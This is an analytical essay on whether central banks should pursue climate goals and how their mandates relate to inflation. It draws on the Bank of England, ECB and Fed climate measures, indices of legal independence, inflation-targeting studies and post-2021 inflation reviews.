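Once central banks had the job of watching for threats to the whole financial system, climate change was hard to leave out. Mark Carney, then Governor of the Bank of England, told insurers in September 2015 that floods and storms, or an abrupt shift away from fossil fuels, could cause financial firms heavy losses. Campaigners and some officials later asked central banks to go further and use their bond purchases and loans to help the economy cut its emissions.

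People on both sides of this debate often conflate two claims. The *risk claim* is that climate change affects prices and bank losses, so a central bank must take it into account to do its existing job. The *transition claim* is that a central bank should promote the move to clean energy. A central bank can act on the risk claim under almost any mandate, but it can act on the transition claim only if someone with the authority to instruct it has told it to.

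### A coal bond and a solar bond

Suppose a central bank can buy a one-year bond from a profitable coal-power company or a twenty-year bond from a solar company whose panels stand on a flood plain. If the bank cares only about avoiding losses, it should probably buy the coal bond. The coal company will almost certainly repay before a new carbon tax can ruin it, while a flood could bankrupt the solar company at any time in the next twenty years. If the bank wants to speed up the transition to clean energy, it should buy the solar bond. Usually the two goals favour the same purchase, because companies with high emissions are more exposed to carbon taxes. In those cases, officials can cite whichever goal is easier to defend.

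The risk claim is fairly easy to support for prices. In *Global warming and heat extremes to enhance inflationary pressures*, Kotz and colleagues (2024) estimated that the extreme summer heat of 2022 added 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points to food price inflation in Europe. A central bank that ignored such effects would forecast badly. But it needs only better forecasts to deal with them, and they give it no reason to favour one company's bonds over another's. According to ABC Money, the Bank of England accepts that monetary policy cannot stop higher energy prices from reaching households. Monetary policy cannot stop a failed harvest from raising food prices either.

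The claim is more contested for financial stability. In *Central Banks and Climate* (2020), the economist John Cochrane doubted that climate change threatens the financial system at all. The damage arrives over decades, most bank loans fall due much sooner, and a slow decline in the value of oil companies is unlikely to set off a run on banks. This is a good objection to the idea that gradual warming will cause a financial crisis like that of 2008. It applies less well to a sudden change in policy or to insurers withdrawing from a whole coastline, though nobody can say with much confidence how large those losses would be.

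Few central banks have a law that plainly supports the transition claim. *Central bank mandates, sustainability objectives and the promotion of green finance* (Dikau and Volz, 2021) examined the mandates of 135 central banks. Only 12 per cent had an explicit sustainability goal, which need not mention climate. Another 40 per cent had a duty to support the government's policies, which usually included environmental aims. Nearly half had neither. Some laws have changed since that count. In 2021, for example, Hungary's parliament added support for the government's environmental policy to its central bank's duties.

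Britain and the euro area belong to the 40 per cent, so the instruction there depends on what the government's policy happens to be.

### How the Bank of England tilted its bonds

In March 2021 the Chancellor, Rishi Sunak, added climate to the Monetary Policy Committee's remit by letter, without Parliament amending the 1998 Act. He wrote that the government now wanted growth that was "environmentally sustainable and consistent with the transition to a net zero economy", meaning one that adds no more greenhouse gas to the air than it removes. He left the inflation target at 2 per cent.

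The Bank of England held about £20 billion of company bonds, roughly 2 per cent of everything it had bought to support the economy, and the rest was government debt. This gave it much less to work with than suggested by a supporter quoted in Financial Reporter's *Bank of England instructed to align monetary policy with net zero target*, who thought central banks could "make or break" the government's climate commitments.

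The Bank published its method in November 2021. It had been buying company bonds since 2016 to lower firms' borrowing costs, and when one matured it spent the proceeds on others. It now excluded companies that mined coal for power stations and scored the rest on four things: their emissions relative to revenue, how far they had already cut emissions, whether they had a target for further cuts, and whether they published climate information. Within each industry, it would buy more bonds from high-scoring companies and fewer from low-scoring ones, so that a steelmaker or a power company would still gain by improving.

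The Bank aimed to cut the portfolio's average carbon intensity by 25 per cent by 2025. A company's carbon intensity is its emissions divided by its revenue, and the average weights each company by its share of the portfolio. If the Bank held equal amounts of bonds from two power companies, one emitting 200 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each £1 million of revenue and the other 600, the average would be 400. Shifting money until three-quarters of it was in the cleaner company would lower the average to 300, meeting the target.

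Neither company has cut its emissions at that point. The Bank hoped that the dirtier company would face slightly higher borrowing costs and clean up to win back its share. Inflation also lowers measured carbon intensity. If both companies raise their prices by 10 per cent and burn as much fuel as before, their carbon intensity falls by about 9 per cent.

This was a transition measure, since the target did not cover how much money the Bank might lose. In his remit, Sunak had anticipated the difficulty of choosing among companies and told the committee to work with the government on governance whenever its purchases affected who received credit.

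Rising inflation ended the tilt soon after it began. In February 2022 the committee voted to stop replacing maturing bonds and to sell the company bonds it held, and the Bank finished its sales programme in June 2023. By May 2026, the Bank's purchase facility held only government bonds, according to a letter HM Treasury published.

### What the letters said from 2021 to 2026

The climate wording remained after the bonds were gone. The Treasury describes the government's economic policy to the MPC and the FPC in very similar language. The comparison below uses the MPC letters for 2021 and 2024 and the FPC letters for 2025 and 2026, the last of which is HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026).

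| Line in the economic policy | March 2021 | November 2024 | November 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The growth it aims for | "strong, sustainable and balanced" | "broad-based and resilient" | As in 2024 | As in 2024 |
| How the economy reaches net zero | Structural reform, "including through regulation" | Investment and sound public finances, to "accelerate" the transition | As in 2024 | As in 2024 |
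| The economy it should reach | "environmentally sustainable and resilient net zero" | "climate resilient, nature positive and net zero" | As in 2024 | As in 2024 |
| What finance should do | Support the transition to net zero | As in 2021 | As in 2021 | As in 2021 |

Sunak included a separate sentence on climate in the covering letter of March 2021. Seven months later, he dropped that sentence but kept the same climate lines in the remit, which he said he was restating to confirm the government's commitment to low inflation (Sunak, 2021, *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC)*). Reeves made the largest change in 2024 by moving net zero from the line on structural reform to the one on investment. In 2026, HM Treasury rewrote the neighbouring line on industrial strategy but did not change either climate line.

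None of these versions gives the MPC an emissions figure, a date or a tool. The Treasury doesn't check the result either. In October 2025 an MP asked what assessment the Chancellor, who sets the goal, had made of the committee's progress in speeding up the transition to net zero. Rigby (2025), in *Economic Growth*, replied for the Treasury that the government does not comment on "the conduct or effectiveness of monetary policy", although the Chancellor is supposed to do so when replying to open letters.

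Five months later, Livermore (2026), in *Bank of England*, told peers that the government had no plans to change the MPC's remit. When he summed up the policy that the committee must support, he quoted the sentence on growth but not the lines on climate.

HM Treasury's letters to the FPC contain both claims. In November 2025, the Treasury listed net zero under the government's economic policy, which the committee supports only as a secondary goal. Elsewhere in the letter, it asked the committee to keep treating climate risks as "relevant to its primary objective" of financial stability, and to include severe climate scenarios in its stress tests where appropriate. Legal 500 reports that in the 2026 letter the Treasury again treated climate risks as part of the primary goal and asked how damage to nature could make them worse.

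The passage on risk can evidently change what the Bank's staff work on, even though the committee has to consider serious risks anyway and the wording doesn't change the Bank's legal duties. Claeys, Poensgen and colleagues, who wanted stronger climate wording in the letters, say that climate risks fall squarely within the Bank's core mandate. But they also report that Bailey told a House of Lords committee that the Bank cut the resources it devoted to climate and shifted its attention to operational and cyber risks after the previous government removed climate change from the FPC's letter in 2023.

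The Bank now mostly describes its climate work in terms of the risk claim. Bank of England (2026), an update on cutting its own emissions, refers to responding to climate change where it creates "material risks to monetary and financial stability".

### Bonds and collateral in the euro area

The ECB had a far larger stock of company bonds, worth more than €340 billion in 2022. That July it said it would tilt its reinvestments from October towards companies that scored better on past emissions, plans to cut emissions and the quality of their reporting. It stopped reinvesting under its main purchase programme in July 2023 and under its pandemic programme at the end of 2024, so, as in Britain, there were no purchases left to tilt.

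The ECB can also take account of climate when it decides how much to lend against collateral. Commercial banks that borrow from the ECB must hand over assets as security, and the ECB lends less than the assets are worth in case it has to sell them at a loss. In July 2025 the ECB said that in the second half of 2026 it would introduce a "climate factor", which could reduce the amount it lends against company bonds. If the ECB would normally lend €90 against a €100 bond, a 5 per cent reduction would lower the loan to €85.50. The size of the reduction depends on the company's industry, the company itself and how long the bond has left to run.

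A factor that grows with the life of the bond fits the claim that the ECB is managing risk, because it rises with the ECB's chance of losing money. The ECB needs no climate mandate to use it, since any lender may protect itself against losses. The bond tilt is harder to classify because a company with a good plan for 2030 may be less likely to default, but the ECB also said in 2022 that it wanted to support the green transition in line with the EU's climate goals.

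To justify acting on climate, the ECB relies on its secondary objective of supporting the EU's economic policies. Another article of the treaty requires the EU to take account of environmental protection in all its policies. But the treaty also requires the ECB to respect an open market economy with free competition, which many people had understood to mean buying bonds in proportion to what the market had issued. Isabel Schnabel, a member of the ECB's board, argued in 2021 that the words that follow, about allocating resources efficiently, support departing from those proportions when market prices ignore the damage from emissions. Her reading is reasonable economics, but it requires unelected officials to decide where market prices are wrong.

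### America withdraws

The Federal Reserve has neither an environmental goal nor a duty to support the government's policies. Jerome Powell, then its Chairman, therefore said in a speech in Stockholm in January 2023 that it would be inappropriate, without explicit legislation, for the Fed to use interest rates or bank supervision to promote a greener economy. "We are not, and will not be, a 'climate policymaker'," he said. But he accepted a narrow responsibility to see that banks understood and managed their climate risks.

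The Fed's actions broadly matched his description. It never tilted its bond purchases. In 2023 it asked the six largest banks to estimate their losses in various climate scenarios, without changing how much capital they had to hold. That year it also joined two other regulators in publishing principles for how large banks should manage climate risk.

In December 2020 the Fed had also joined the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors that shares research on climate. It left on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, saying that the network's work had broadened into areas outside the Fed's mandate. The timing suggests that politics mattered too, although the stated reason was consistent with what Powell had said two years earlier. In October 2025 the three regulators withdrew their principles, saying that existing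 rules already required banks to manage all their material risks.

Members of Congress were still complaining about the Fed's work on climate in July 2026. French Hill accused the Fed of "mission creep" at his committee's hearing with Warsh. He blamed "partisan actors" who had used the Fed to pursue policies they could not get through Congress, and gave "trying to make the Fed a climate regulator" as an example (House Financial Services Committee, *Chairman Hill*). William Timmons, a Republican from South Carolina, said many Americans wondered whether "climate-related financial regulation" had taken the Fed beyond its mandate (House Financial Services Committee).

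A scenario exercise and some withdrawn guidance are weak evidence that the Fed is a climate regulator. Hill's general point that decisions of great political importance belong to Congress is stronger, and Powell had more or less conceded it.

### Who should choose the winners?

The mission-creep argument is strongest when based on the reasons for central bank independence. Politicians have trouble keeping promises about emissions, as they do about inflation. But cutting emissions also means deciding whether coal miners, drivers or taxpayers should bear the cost, and an elected government can compensate the losers. A central bank that buys fewer bonds from a cement company makes a small part of that decision without a vote, and it cannot compensate anyone.

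The officials would also be using authority they received for a different purpose. Powell warned in Stockholm that taking on new goals without a clear mandate would weaken the case for the Fed's independence. A president who dislikes the Fed's climate policy would have a reason to take control of the whole institution, including its decisions on interest rates.

Another worry is that a climate goal could make a central bank less focused. Taylor, of the Bank of England's MPC, said that a clear price goal "unifies the committee around a shared end point". A bank that accepts climate as a goal will also find it harder to refuse other worthy causes. The British letters support this to some extent, since the FPC's 2025 letter placed green finance alongside home ownership and the revival of the stock market.

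Defenders of the British tilt can answer most of this. An elected Chancellor set out the government's policy in a letter to the Bank, and Parliament had already told the Bank to support that policy. An official who ignored the letter because she disagreed with it would herself be exceeding her authority. That reply works less well in the euro area, where the treaty lists many aims and forbids anyone to instruct the ECB on which to choose. It fails in the United States, because Congress has given no such instruction. Even in Britain the authority is weak, since MPs never voted on the letter's wording.

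The second reply is that a supposedly neutral portfolio also favours some firms. A central bank that buys bonds in proportion to what companies have issued gives most help to the companies that issue most, such as carmakers and power companies, which have large plants to finance. A small renewable-energy developer that borrows from its local bank gets no direct help. Matikainen, Campiglio and Zenghelis (2017), in *The climate impact of quantitative easing*, found that about 62 per cent of the ECB's company bond purchases were in manufacturing and in electricity and gas production. Those industries produced about 59 per cent of the euro area's greenhouse gas emissions but only 18 per cent of its economic output.

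This shows that no portfolio is neutral in its effects, but not that officials should choose the portfolio. Buying in proportion to the market is at least a rule anyone can check, and it leaves little room for officials' own preferences. Anyone could check the Bank of England's 25 per cent target too, but the Bank had chosen the figure. A legislature that wants a tilt could set its size, as the Chancellor sets the inflation target.

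Giving a central bank a climate goal would probably not help the climate much. Ferrari and Nispi Landi, in *Whatever it takes to save the planet?* (2020), modelled a central bank that temporarily shifts its bond purchases towards clean companies, and found only a small effect on emissions. Other investors buy many of the bonds that the central bank no longer wants, so the dirtier companies' borrowing costs hardly rise.

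Claeys and colleagues want the Bank of England to use a more powerful tool, lending cheaply to banks that finance green projects. They argue that this would also support price stability, presumably because more clean energy would leave Britain less exposed to gas prices. But cheap loans increase spending straight away. If inflation is already too high, the Bank would have to offset this by charging other borrowers higher interest rates, so a family with a mortgage would help pay for a wind farm. That may be good policy, but it is close to a tax and a subsidy, which Parliament normally votes on.

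### Did climate work distract anyone from inflation?

Critics often mention climate work and the inflation of 2021 to 2023 together. Warsh argued in a speech in April 2025, before he became Chairman, that the Fed's ventures into other fields had contributed to errors in its main job. Proving this would require evidence such as minutes showing that officials kept rates low to help green investment, or records of staff moving from inflation forecasts to climate models. Neither Hill nor Timmons cited such evidence in July.

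Bailey's account of 2023 is the closest thing to evidence about resources. It confirms that climate work uses staff whom the Bank could employ elsewhere. But when the Bank freed those staff, it turned to operational and cyber risks, so climate work had apparently been competing for staff with other stability work rather than with inflation forecasting.

A comparison between central banks doesn't help the critics much either:

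| Central bank | Climate measures by the end of 2022 | First rate rise | Peak inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Network membership, no tilt | March 2022 | 9.1% |
| Bank of England | A brief bond tilt | December 2021 | 11.1% |
| ECB | A larger bond tilt | July 2022 | 10.6% |

If climate work had delayed interest rate rises, the Fed, which did the least of it, should have raised rates first, but the Bank of England did. The ECB did the most climate work and raised rates last, which fits the critics' argument better. Three cases can't settle the matter, particularly as Europe depended far more than America on Russian gas. The Congressional Research Service attributes the Fed's late start mainly to a mistaken forecast. Preparing a climate speech leaves a governor less time to study wages, but nobody has measured whether this affected a decision.

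Raising interest rates to control inflation can conflict with climate goals. Wind and solar farms cost a lot to build and little to run, so high rates hurt them more than they hurt gas plants. Schnabel, who had argued for the ECB's climate measures, addressed this conflict in Stockholm on the same day that Powell spoke there. She said the ECB should keep raising rates anyway, because high inflation would itself harm the transition. By September the ECB had raised its main rate by another two percentage points.

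## Do narrow mandates bring lower inflation, and do they cost jobs?

Three central banks were too few to show whether climate work had delayed interest rate rises, and researchers face the same difficulty on a larger scale in studying how mandates affect inflation and employment. In theory, a narrow mandate should lower average inflation but might make recessions deeper after an oil shock. The evidence links some features of central bank laws to low inflation, but it is not clear that having a single goal is one of them. The main studies have not found a clear loss of jobs from narrow mandates either, though most of them could have missed one.

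### Four large economies

In its 2026 assessment, the Congressional Research Service compared the United States with three economies whose central banks put price stability first. These are the average yearly rises in consumer prices:

| Economy | Main goal | 2000–2020 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area | Stable prices | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Japan | Stable prices | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Switzerland | Stable prices | 0.4% | 1.4% |
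| United States | Employment and stable prices | 2.1% | 4.5% |

America had the highest inflation in both periods, but this is weaker evidence for narrow mandates than it seems, because Japan and Switzerland had years of falling prices that their central banks did not want. Japan's central bank has aimed for 2 per cent inflation since 2013 and aimed lower before that. If inflation below target counts as a miss, as it does in Britain, the Research Service thinks the United States arguably came closer to its goal than Japan or Switzerland did between 2000 and 2020.

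Inflation also differed widely among the three economies with narrow mandates. After 2020, average inflation in the euro area was 2.8 percentage points higher than in Switzerland, but only 0.3 points lower than in the United States. Something other than the ranking of goals must explain most of the gap with Switzerland, and could easily explain all of the gap with the United States. Because the United States is the only dual-mandate economy in the table, anything peculiar to it, such as its energy supply or its government's budget, can look like an effect of the Fed's mandate.

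The figures for jobs don't show a consistent link to the type of mandate either. Since 2000, Japan and Switzerland have had lower average unemployment than the United States and a larger share of working-age people in work, while the euro area has done worse on both measures. But an average over more than twenty years is a poor test, because any job losses from a narrow mandate should come mainly in the few years after a supply shock.

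### Turning a law into a number

To compare more countries, researchers give each central bank law a score. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, did this for 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. They graded 16 features of each law from 0 to 1, including the governor's term of office and the limits on lending to the government, and combined them into an index of legal independence. The clause that states the bank's goals makes up 15 per cent of the index:

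| What the law says about goals | Score |
|---|---|
| Price stability is the main or only goal, and the bank has the final word if it conflicts with the government's other aims | 1.00 |
| Price stability is the only goal | 0.80 |
| Price stability is listed with compatible goals, such as a stable banking system | 0.60 |
| Price stability is listed with goals that may conflict with it, such as full employment | 0.40 |
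| The law states no goals | 0.20 |
| The law states goals but leaves out price stability | 0.00 |

A law that sets full employment beside stable prices, as America's does, fits the description for a score of 0.40. Replacing both goals with price stability alone would raise the score for that clause to 0.80 and the whole index by 0.06. The bank would look more independent, although the government had given up none of its power over it. Cukierman and colleagues recognised this, saying that the goals clause measures how "conservative" a bank's charter is, in Rogoff's sense of putting a heavy weight on inflation, and not how free the bank is from the government.

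Another widely used index, by contrast, does not mark a bank down for having a second goal. According to *Beyond the central bank independence veil* (Masciandaro and Romelli, 2022), the index by Grilli, Masciandaro and Tabellini gives a bank one point out of 16 if the law makes monetary stability "one of its primary objectives", so a bank with a dual mandate could earn the full point. The index does reward a bank for having fewer responsibilities, since it gives two points to a central bank that has no part in supervising commercial banks.

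### Does the goals clause predict inflation?

Cukierman and colleagues tested the parts of their index against inflation, decade by decade. They measured inflation as the share of its value that money loses in a year, so that a few countries with very high inflation would not dominate the results. Among industrial countries, the goals clause had practically no relationship with inflation. In developing countries, moving from the bottom of the scale to the top was associated with money losing about 8 percentage points less of its value each year, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

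That is weak evidence that goals don't matter. Strict features tend to occur together in the same law, so their effects are hard to separate, and none of the other legal features was significant at the usual 5 per cent level in that test either. The researchers therefore tested the whole index. In industrial countries, a higher score went with lower inflation. They traced this to the limits on lending to the government, and the goals clause added nothing significant. This makes sense, since a bank that has to create money to cover the government's deficit will struggle to keep prices stable whatever its law says about goals.

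In developing countries, the legal index did not predict inflation, but inflation was higher where governments replaced the governor often. Argentina changed governors almost once a year. Part of this correlation arises because high inflation damages a central bank's standing and makes its governor easier to remove.

Low inflation doesn't always depend on the law. Japan's central bank had one of the lowest legal scores of any industrial country in the 1980s, yet inflation there averaged 3 per cent, the same as in West Germany, which had the highest score. Cukierman and colleagues credited Japan's finance ministry, which strongly influenced the bank and was unusually averse to inflation.

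*Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, an older Congressional Research Service review, reports that in industrial countries, greater central bank independence, as some indices measure it, goes with low and steady inflation and has no apparent effect on output or how much it varies. If low inflation had greatly reduced production in these countries, output should have been lower where central banks were more independent. But these indices also measure more than a bank's goals, so the finding applies only indirectly to narrow mandates.

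Newer indices are much broader. Romelli's *Data on Central Bank Independence* scores 155 central banks on 42 criteria and treats objectives as one of six dimensions. Garriga's *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (2025) covers 192 countries from 1970 to 2023 and treats objectives as one of four dimensions. Both score every change in the law, so researchers can study what happened after a reform instead of comparing countries at a single date.

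With an earlier version of Romelli's index, Masciandaro and Romelli studied 57 countries between 1972 and 2014. In their preliminary results, moving from no independence to full independence was associated with inflation roughly 4 percentage points lower. If a country drops its employment goal, its objectives score rises from 0.40 to 0.80 and its whole index by about 0.07, which implies that inflation falls by about 0.3 of a percentage point at first, and by more as the effect builds up. But this assumes that each dimension matters equally, and the 1992 results give good reason to doubt that. *Central Bank Independence in the World. A New Dataset*, which added almost 100 countries that earlier studies had usually left out, also found that the links between independence and inflation, unemployment or growth were very sensitive to which countries were included.

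### Would inflation have fallen anyway?

Other researchers have studied inflation targets, which are easier to date than changes in legal wording. Ball and Sheridan (2004), in *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?*, compared seven rich countries that adopted targets in the 1990s with thirteen that did not. Average inflation in the seven fell from 5.8 per cent between 1985 and the start of targeting to 1.9 per cent afterwards, while in the other thirteen it fell from 3.7 per cent to just under 2. The fall was about 2.2 points larger in the countries with targets.

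Ball and Sheridan thought most of the apparent benefit was regression to the mean. A country with unusually high inflation has often had some bad luck, and inflation tends to fall when the luck changes, whatever the central bank does. They compare this to a consultant who tells baseball players to sleep beside their bats. Only the worst hitters are desperate enough to try it, and their averages then improve more than everyone else's because they started lower.

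They therefore compared countries that had started with similar inflation. Their estimates imply that a country that began at 5.8 per cent and never adopted a target would have ended at about 2.4 per cent. The countries that adopted targets ended at 1.9 per cent, so the target may have lowered inflation by about half a percentage point, though the difference could have been chance. Portugal's inflation fell from 10.6 to 3.5 per cent without a target.

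They also found no sign that targets made inflation steadier or lowered long-term interest rates. Growth was somewhat faster in countries with targets, but the uncertainty around the estimate runs from a loss of about 0.8 percentage points a year to a gain of about 2.6, so the study cannot rule out a serious loss of output.

The best reply is based on this imprecision. Geraats, a Cambridge economist, used simulations to argue that the tests lack the statistical power to detect an effect even where targeting has been highly effective. Ball and Sheridan's results partly support her. At the usual confidence level, they are compatible with a target that lowers inflation by more than a full percentage point, a reduction most governments would welcome.

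In their review of the dispute, Mishkin and Schmidt-Hebbel noted that inflation and its volatility fell around the world in the 1990s, and that inflation-targeting countries did no better than countries without targets, such as Germany and the United States. *An assessment of the performance of inflation targeting*, a more recent review, largely supports the sceptics, concluding that the credit given to targeting for low inflation "has run ahead of the evidence".

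A further problem is that the countries that target inflation aren't always the ones with narrow mandates. Canada counts as a targeter, although its law gives the central bank several broad aims, including steadier employment, and does not put stable prices first. Germany is classed as a non-targeter because the Bundesbank set targets for the money supply, even though its law was among the clearest in the world in favour of stable prices. Most of the other countries without inflation targets were preparing to join the euro, which meant holding their exchange rates steady and meeting common entry conditions. Ball and Sheridan were therefore comparing inflation targets with several other kinds of commitment, and their results don't show what happens when a legislature removes an employment goal.

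### A model that favours two goals

In a model, economists can change a central bank's mandate and hold everything else constant. Debortoli, Kim and colleagues (2019) did this in *Designing a Simple Loss Function for Central Banks*, with a type of model that many central banks use. They gave the model's central bank a loss function like the one used earlier, where λ is the weight on output relative to inflation. Then they measured how much worse off households would be than under the best possible policy.

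| Weight on output (λ) | Where the weight comes from | Loss, as a share of household spending | Yearly loss for a household that spends £40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.048 | An influential 2003 model by Michael Woodford | 0.471% | £188 |
| 0.25 | Janet Yellen's 2012 description of the Fed's dual mandate | 0.140% | £56 |
| 1.042 | The best weight in the new model | 0.044% | £18 |

The bank that paid almost no attention to output did the most harm. One reason is that wages, like prices, adjust slowly, and erratic wage rises do harm in the model even though the mandate doesn't mention them. Steadier output also makes wages steadier, at least until λ reaches about 0.1, so an output goal partly stands in for goals the legislature left out.

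Inflation also does less damage in this model than in Woodford's. Inflation is harmful in both because firms raise their prices at different times. Customers move to firms that haven't raised theirs yet, which misdirects production. Debortoli and colleagues used an estimate in which customers switch much less readily, so less production is misdirected. The best weight depends heavily on assumptions like this one. If firms and workers stopped automatically linking their prices and wages to past inflation, the best weight would fall from 1.04 to 0.32. It would also be low in an economy where prices were far more rigid than wages, according to *Designing a Simple Loss Function for Central Banks*, a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics.

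A much simpler simulation produced a similar result. *Monetary Policy and Dark Corners in a stylized Agent-Based Model (2015)* simulates a "toy-world" of many separate firms and a single household sector. In it, a central bank that steered both inflation and output kept the economy stable under a wider range of conditions than one that steered inflation alone. But a bank that reacted too aggressively caused wild swings in unemployment.

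Neither result shows that the law should name two goals. Debortoli and colleagues assume that the central bank keeps its promises, which removes the temptation that led economists to recommend narrow mandates. They also assume that it wants what is best for households. Such a bank could achieve much the same results with a single goal by returning inflation to target slowly.

A legislator who wants a second goal that outsiders can check could use the growth rate of output, which statistical offices publish. The best weight in their table applies to the output gap, which nobody can observe. When they replaced the gap with output growth, the smallest loss they could achieve was 0.302 per cent. That is about seven times the loss with the best weight on the gap, but less than the 0.471 per cent lost by the bank that nearly ignored output.

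### Why nobody can isolate the mandate

Countries choose their central banks' mandates, often in response to recent inflation, so comparing narrow and broad mandates is not like comparing groups assigned at random. Romelli describes how the chronic inflation of the 1970s and 1980s led many governments to make their central banks more independent and to narrow their goals towards price stability. Voters tired of rising prices might have accepted higher interest rates even under the old law. A later fall in inflation could therefore be due to the new mandate, the change in public opinion or regression to the mean. Masciandaro and Romelli tried to allow for this by estimating independence from other information, and still found that it lowered inflation. However, they tested independence as a whole rather than narrow mandates alone.

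The comparison is also difficult because officials behave more alike than their laws suggest. Central banks with a single goal watch employment too. *An assessment of the performance of inflation targeting* cites a 2025 study by Dąbrowski and colleagues of 36 inflation-targeting frameworks, most of which left room to steady output. If two banks both act as though λ were 0.5, a statistician will find no difference between them, even if one bank's law would have let much stricter officials act quite differently. A finding of no difference may therefore reflect the officials' choices more than the effect of the law.

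Two-goal banks have also moved towards the middle. The Fed adopted an inflation target, and New Zealand kept its target while it had an employment goal. Recent comparisons are therefore mostly between banks with only a numerical inflation target and banks with the same target plus a second goal. They cannot show how a bank with several goals and no numerical target would perform. The American experience of the 1970s is not a clear test either, because the Congressional Research Service dates the country's failure to keep prices stable from the late 1960s, about ten years before Congress wrote the present mandate.

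Comparing one country before and after a change in its law avoids some of these difficulties, because the country's industries and energy supply stay much the same from year to year. If Congress passed Hill's bill, the United States would be an important new case. But Congress would be acting after five years of high inflation, so if inflation then fell, researchers would again have to work out how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

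## Who answered for the inflation of 2021–2023?

Central banks with different mandates rarely face the same shock at the same time, but they came close to it after 2020. Covid closed factories and ports while governments and central banks supported spending, so demand recovered faster than supply. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 then drove up the price of energy and food. Inflation rose far above target in all four of these economies:

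| Economy | Central bank's mandate at the time | First rate rise | Latest inflation figure on that day | Peak inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Two goals, unranked | October 2021 | 3.3% | 7.3% |
| United Kingdom | Ranked, prices first | December 2021 | 5.1% | 11.1% |
| United States | Two goals, unranked | March 2022 | 7.9% | 9.1% |
| Euro area | Ranked, prices first | July 2022 | 8.6% | 10.6% |

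New Zealand's bank, which had two goals, raised rates first, and a bank that gave priority to prices raised them last, so the order doesn't follow the mandates. New Zealand's bank might have moved even sooner, but the country went into lockdown the night before its August decision. The comparison is imperfect because New Zealand was already short of workers, so raising rates was the right move for both of the bank's goals.

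### Forecasts that passed every check

The four banks had clearly missed their targets, but it was harder to tell what the officials had done wrong, because each bank aimed to hit its target over the medium term, not every year.

*In retrospect*, a 2022 review by the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's own staff, concluded that policy had been "consistent with its objectives" because the committee had always set policy so that its forecasts of inflation returned to target. By that standard, a committee can meet its objectives while inflation is 7 per cent, as long as it forecasts a return to target.

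Svensson had suggested judging a central bank by its forecast, and Walsh wanted to compare that forecast with private ones in case the bank slanted its own. The Bank of England would have passed both tests in early 2021. According to the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Making an independent Bank of England work better* (2023), the average forecast from other forecasters at the time was for inflation of 1.9 per cent in early 2022 and 1.8 per cent a year later. Inflation was 7 per cent in March 2022 and 10.1 per cent in March 2023. Walsh's comparison can help detect a dishonest forecast, but it can't detect an error that nearly all forecasters share.

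### Errors without authors

New Zealand's law requires a review of monetary policy at least every five years, as the central bank explains in *Our response to the 2022 monetary policy review*. In the first review, the staff accepted that the committee should have tightened policy earlier in 2021, though they thought this would not have fully offset the supply shocks. They also wrote that when the committee cut rates in early 2020, it knew it might regret going so far but preferred the risk of high inflation to the risk of a depression.

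This explanation is useful because it separates a choice from a miscalculation. The gamble was easy to defend in March 2020. The staff conceded that it was a mistake to keep supporting the economy so strongly when the outlook had improved by early 2021.

The bank also asked outside economists to assess the review. One of them, Lawrence Schembri, called it thorough and thoughtful, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand. In the National Party's *Reserve Bank's back-patting exercise falls short* (2022), Nicola Willis, the opposition's finance spokesperson, accused the bank of marking its own homework. She also complained that its staff had hinted at mistakes without saying whether they were avoidable or who should answer for them. The second complaint was hard to answer because the committee decided by consensus and outsiders could not see who had argued for what.

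In Britain, two reviews by people who did not work for the Bank of England found many errors but did not identify who had made them. The Lords committee, whose members included the former Governor Mervyn King, found that persistent inflation partly reflected "errors in the conduct of monetary policy", but it had excluded the Monetary Policy Committee's specific decisions from its inquiry. In July 2023, four months before the committee reported, the Bank's board asked Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, to review the Bank's forecasting. Lord Bridges, who chaired the Lords committee, told the House of Lords (2024) that Bernanke's terms of reference also excluded past decisions, so Bernanke could not ask "what went wrong, and why?"

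Bloomberg's *UK Lawmakers Urge 5-Yearly BOE Review After Inflation 'Errors'* reports that the Bank denied it had been too slow. Bridges compared the official replies to a policeman at a crash telling onlookers there is nothing to see.

### Bad luck or bad judgement?

In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) concluded that unusually large forecasting errors were "probably inevitable". He compared the Bank of England with six other central banks and found that their forecasts had worsened by a similar amount. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate relative to common benchmarks.

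Comparing forecasters is a sensible way to allow for bad luck, but it can miss faults in the methods they all use. Bernanke recognised this, writing that if poor methods had contributed to the errors, those methods were common to central banks in general.

He still found serious faults at the Bank. Some of its software was out of date, and its main economic model had significant shortcomings. Its staff tended to start from the previous forecast and make small changes, which can make them slow to notice that the economy has changed. He also wanted models that did not assume people would always expect inflation to return to target in the long run. The Bank promised to act on all 12 of his recommendations.

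Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025), in *How the Bank of England could have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation*, put more of the blame on judgement. They accept that unpredictable shocks explain part of the failure, but argue that the Bank reacted slowly to its own errors. If a forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low, four underestimates in a row should happen by luck only one time in 16, so such a run is a sign that something has changed, even if the cause is not yet known.

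The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), written by the Bank's own staff, is the best attempt to measure luck. The Bank's mid-2021 forecasts of inflation in late 2022 were more than 8 percentage points too low. The report calculates what the forecasts would have been if the Bank had known about some of the later shocks. Energy prices accounted for about half of the error at the peak, and other global factors for most of the rest. But the same shocks could not fully explain why inflation then stayed high, and after 2022 the Bank's medium-term forecasts were repeatedly too low.

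The 11.1 per cent peak was mostly bad luck, but critics have a stronger case against the slow decline that followed. That verdict comes from the Bank of England's own model, more than three years after the peak. It also covers only the forecasts, and a committee can still set the wrong interest rate for the information it has. British inflation had already reached 5.4 per cent by December 2021, before Russia invaded Ukraine.

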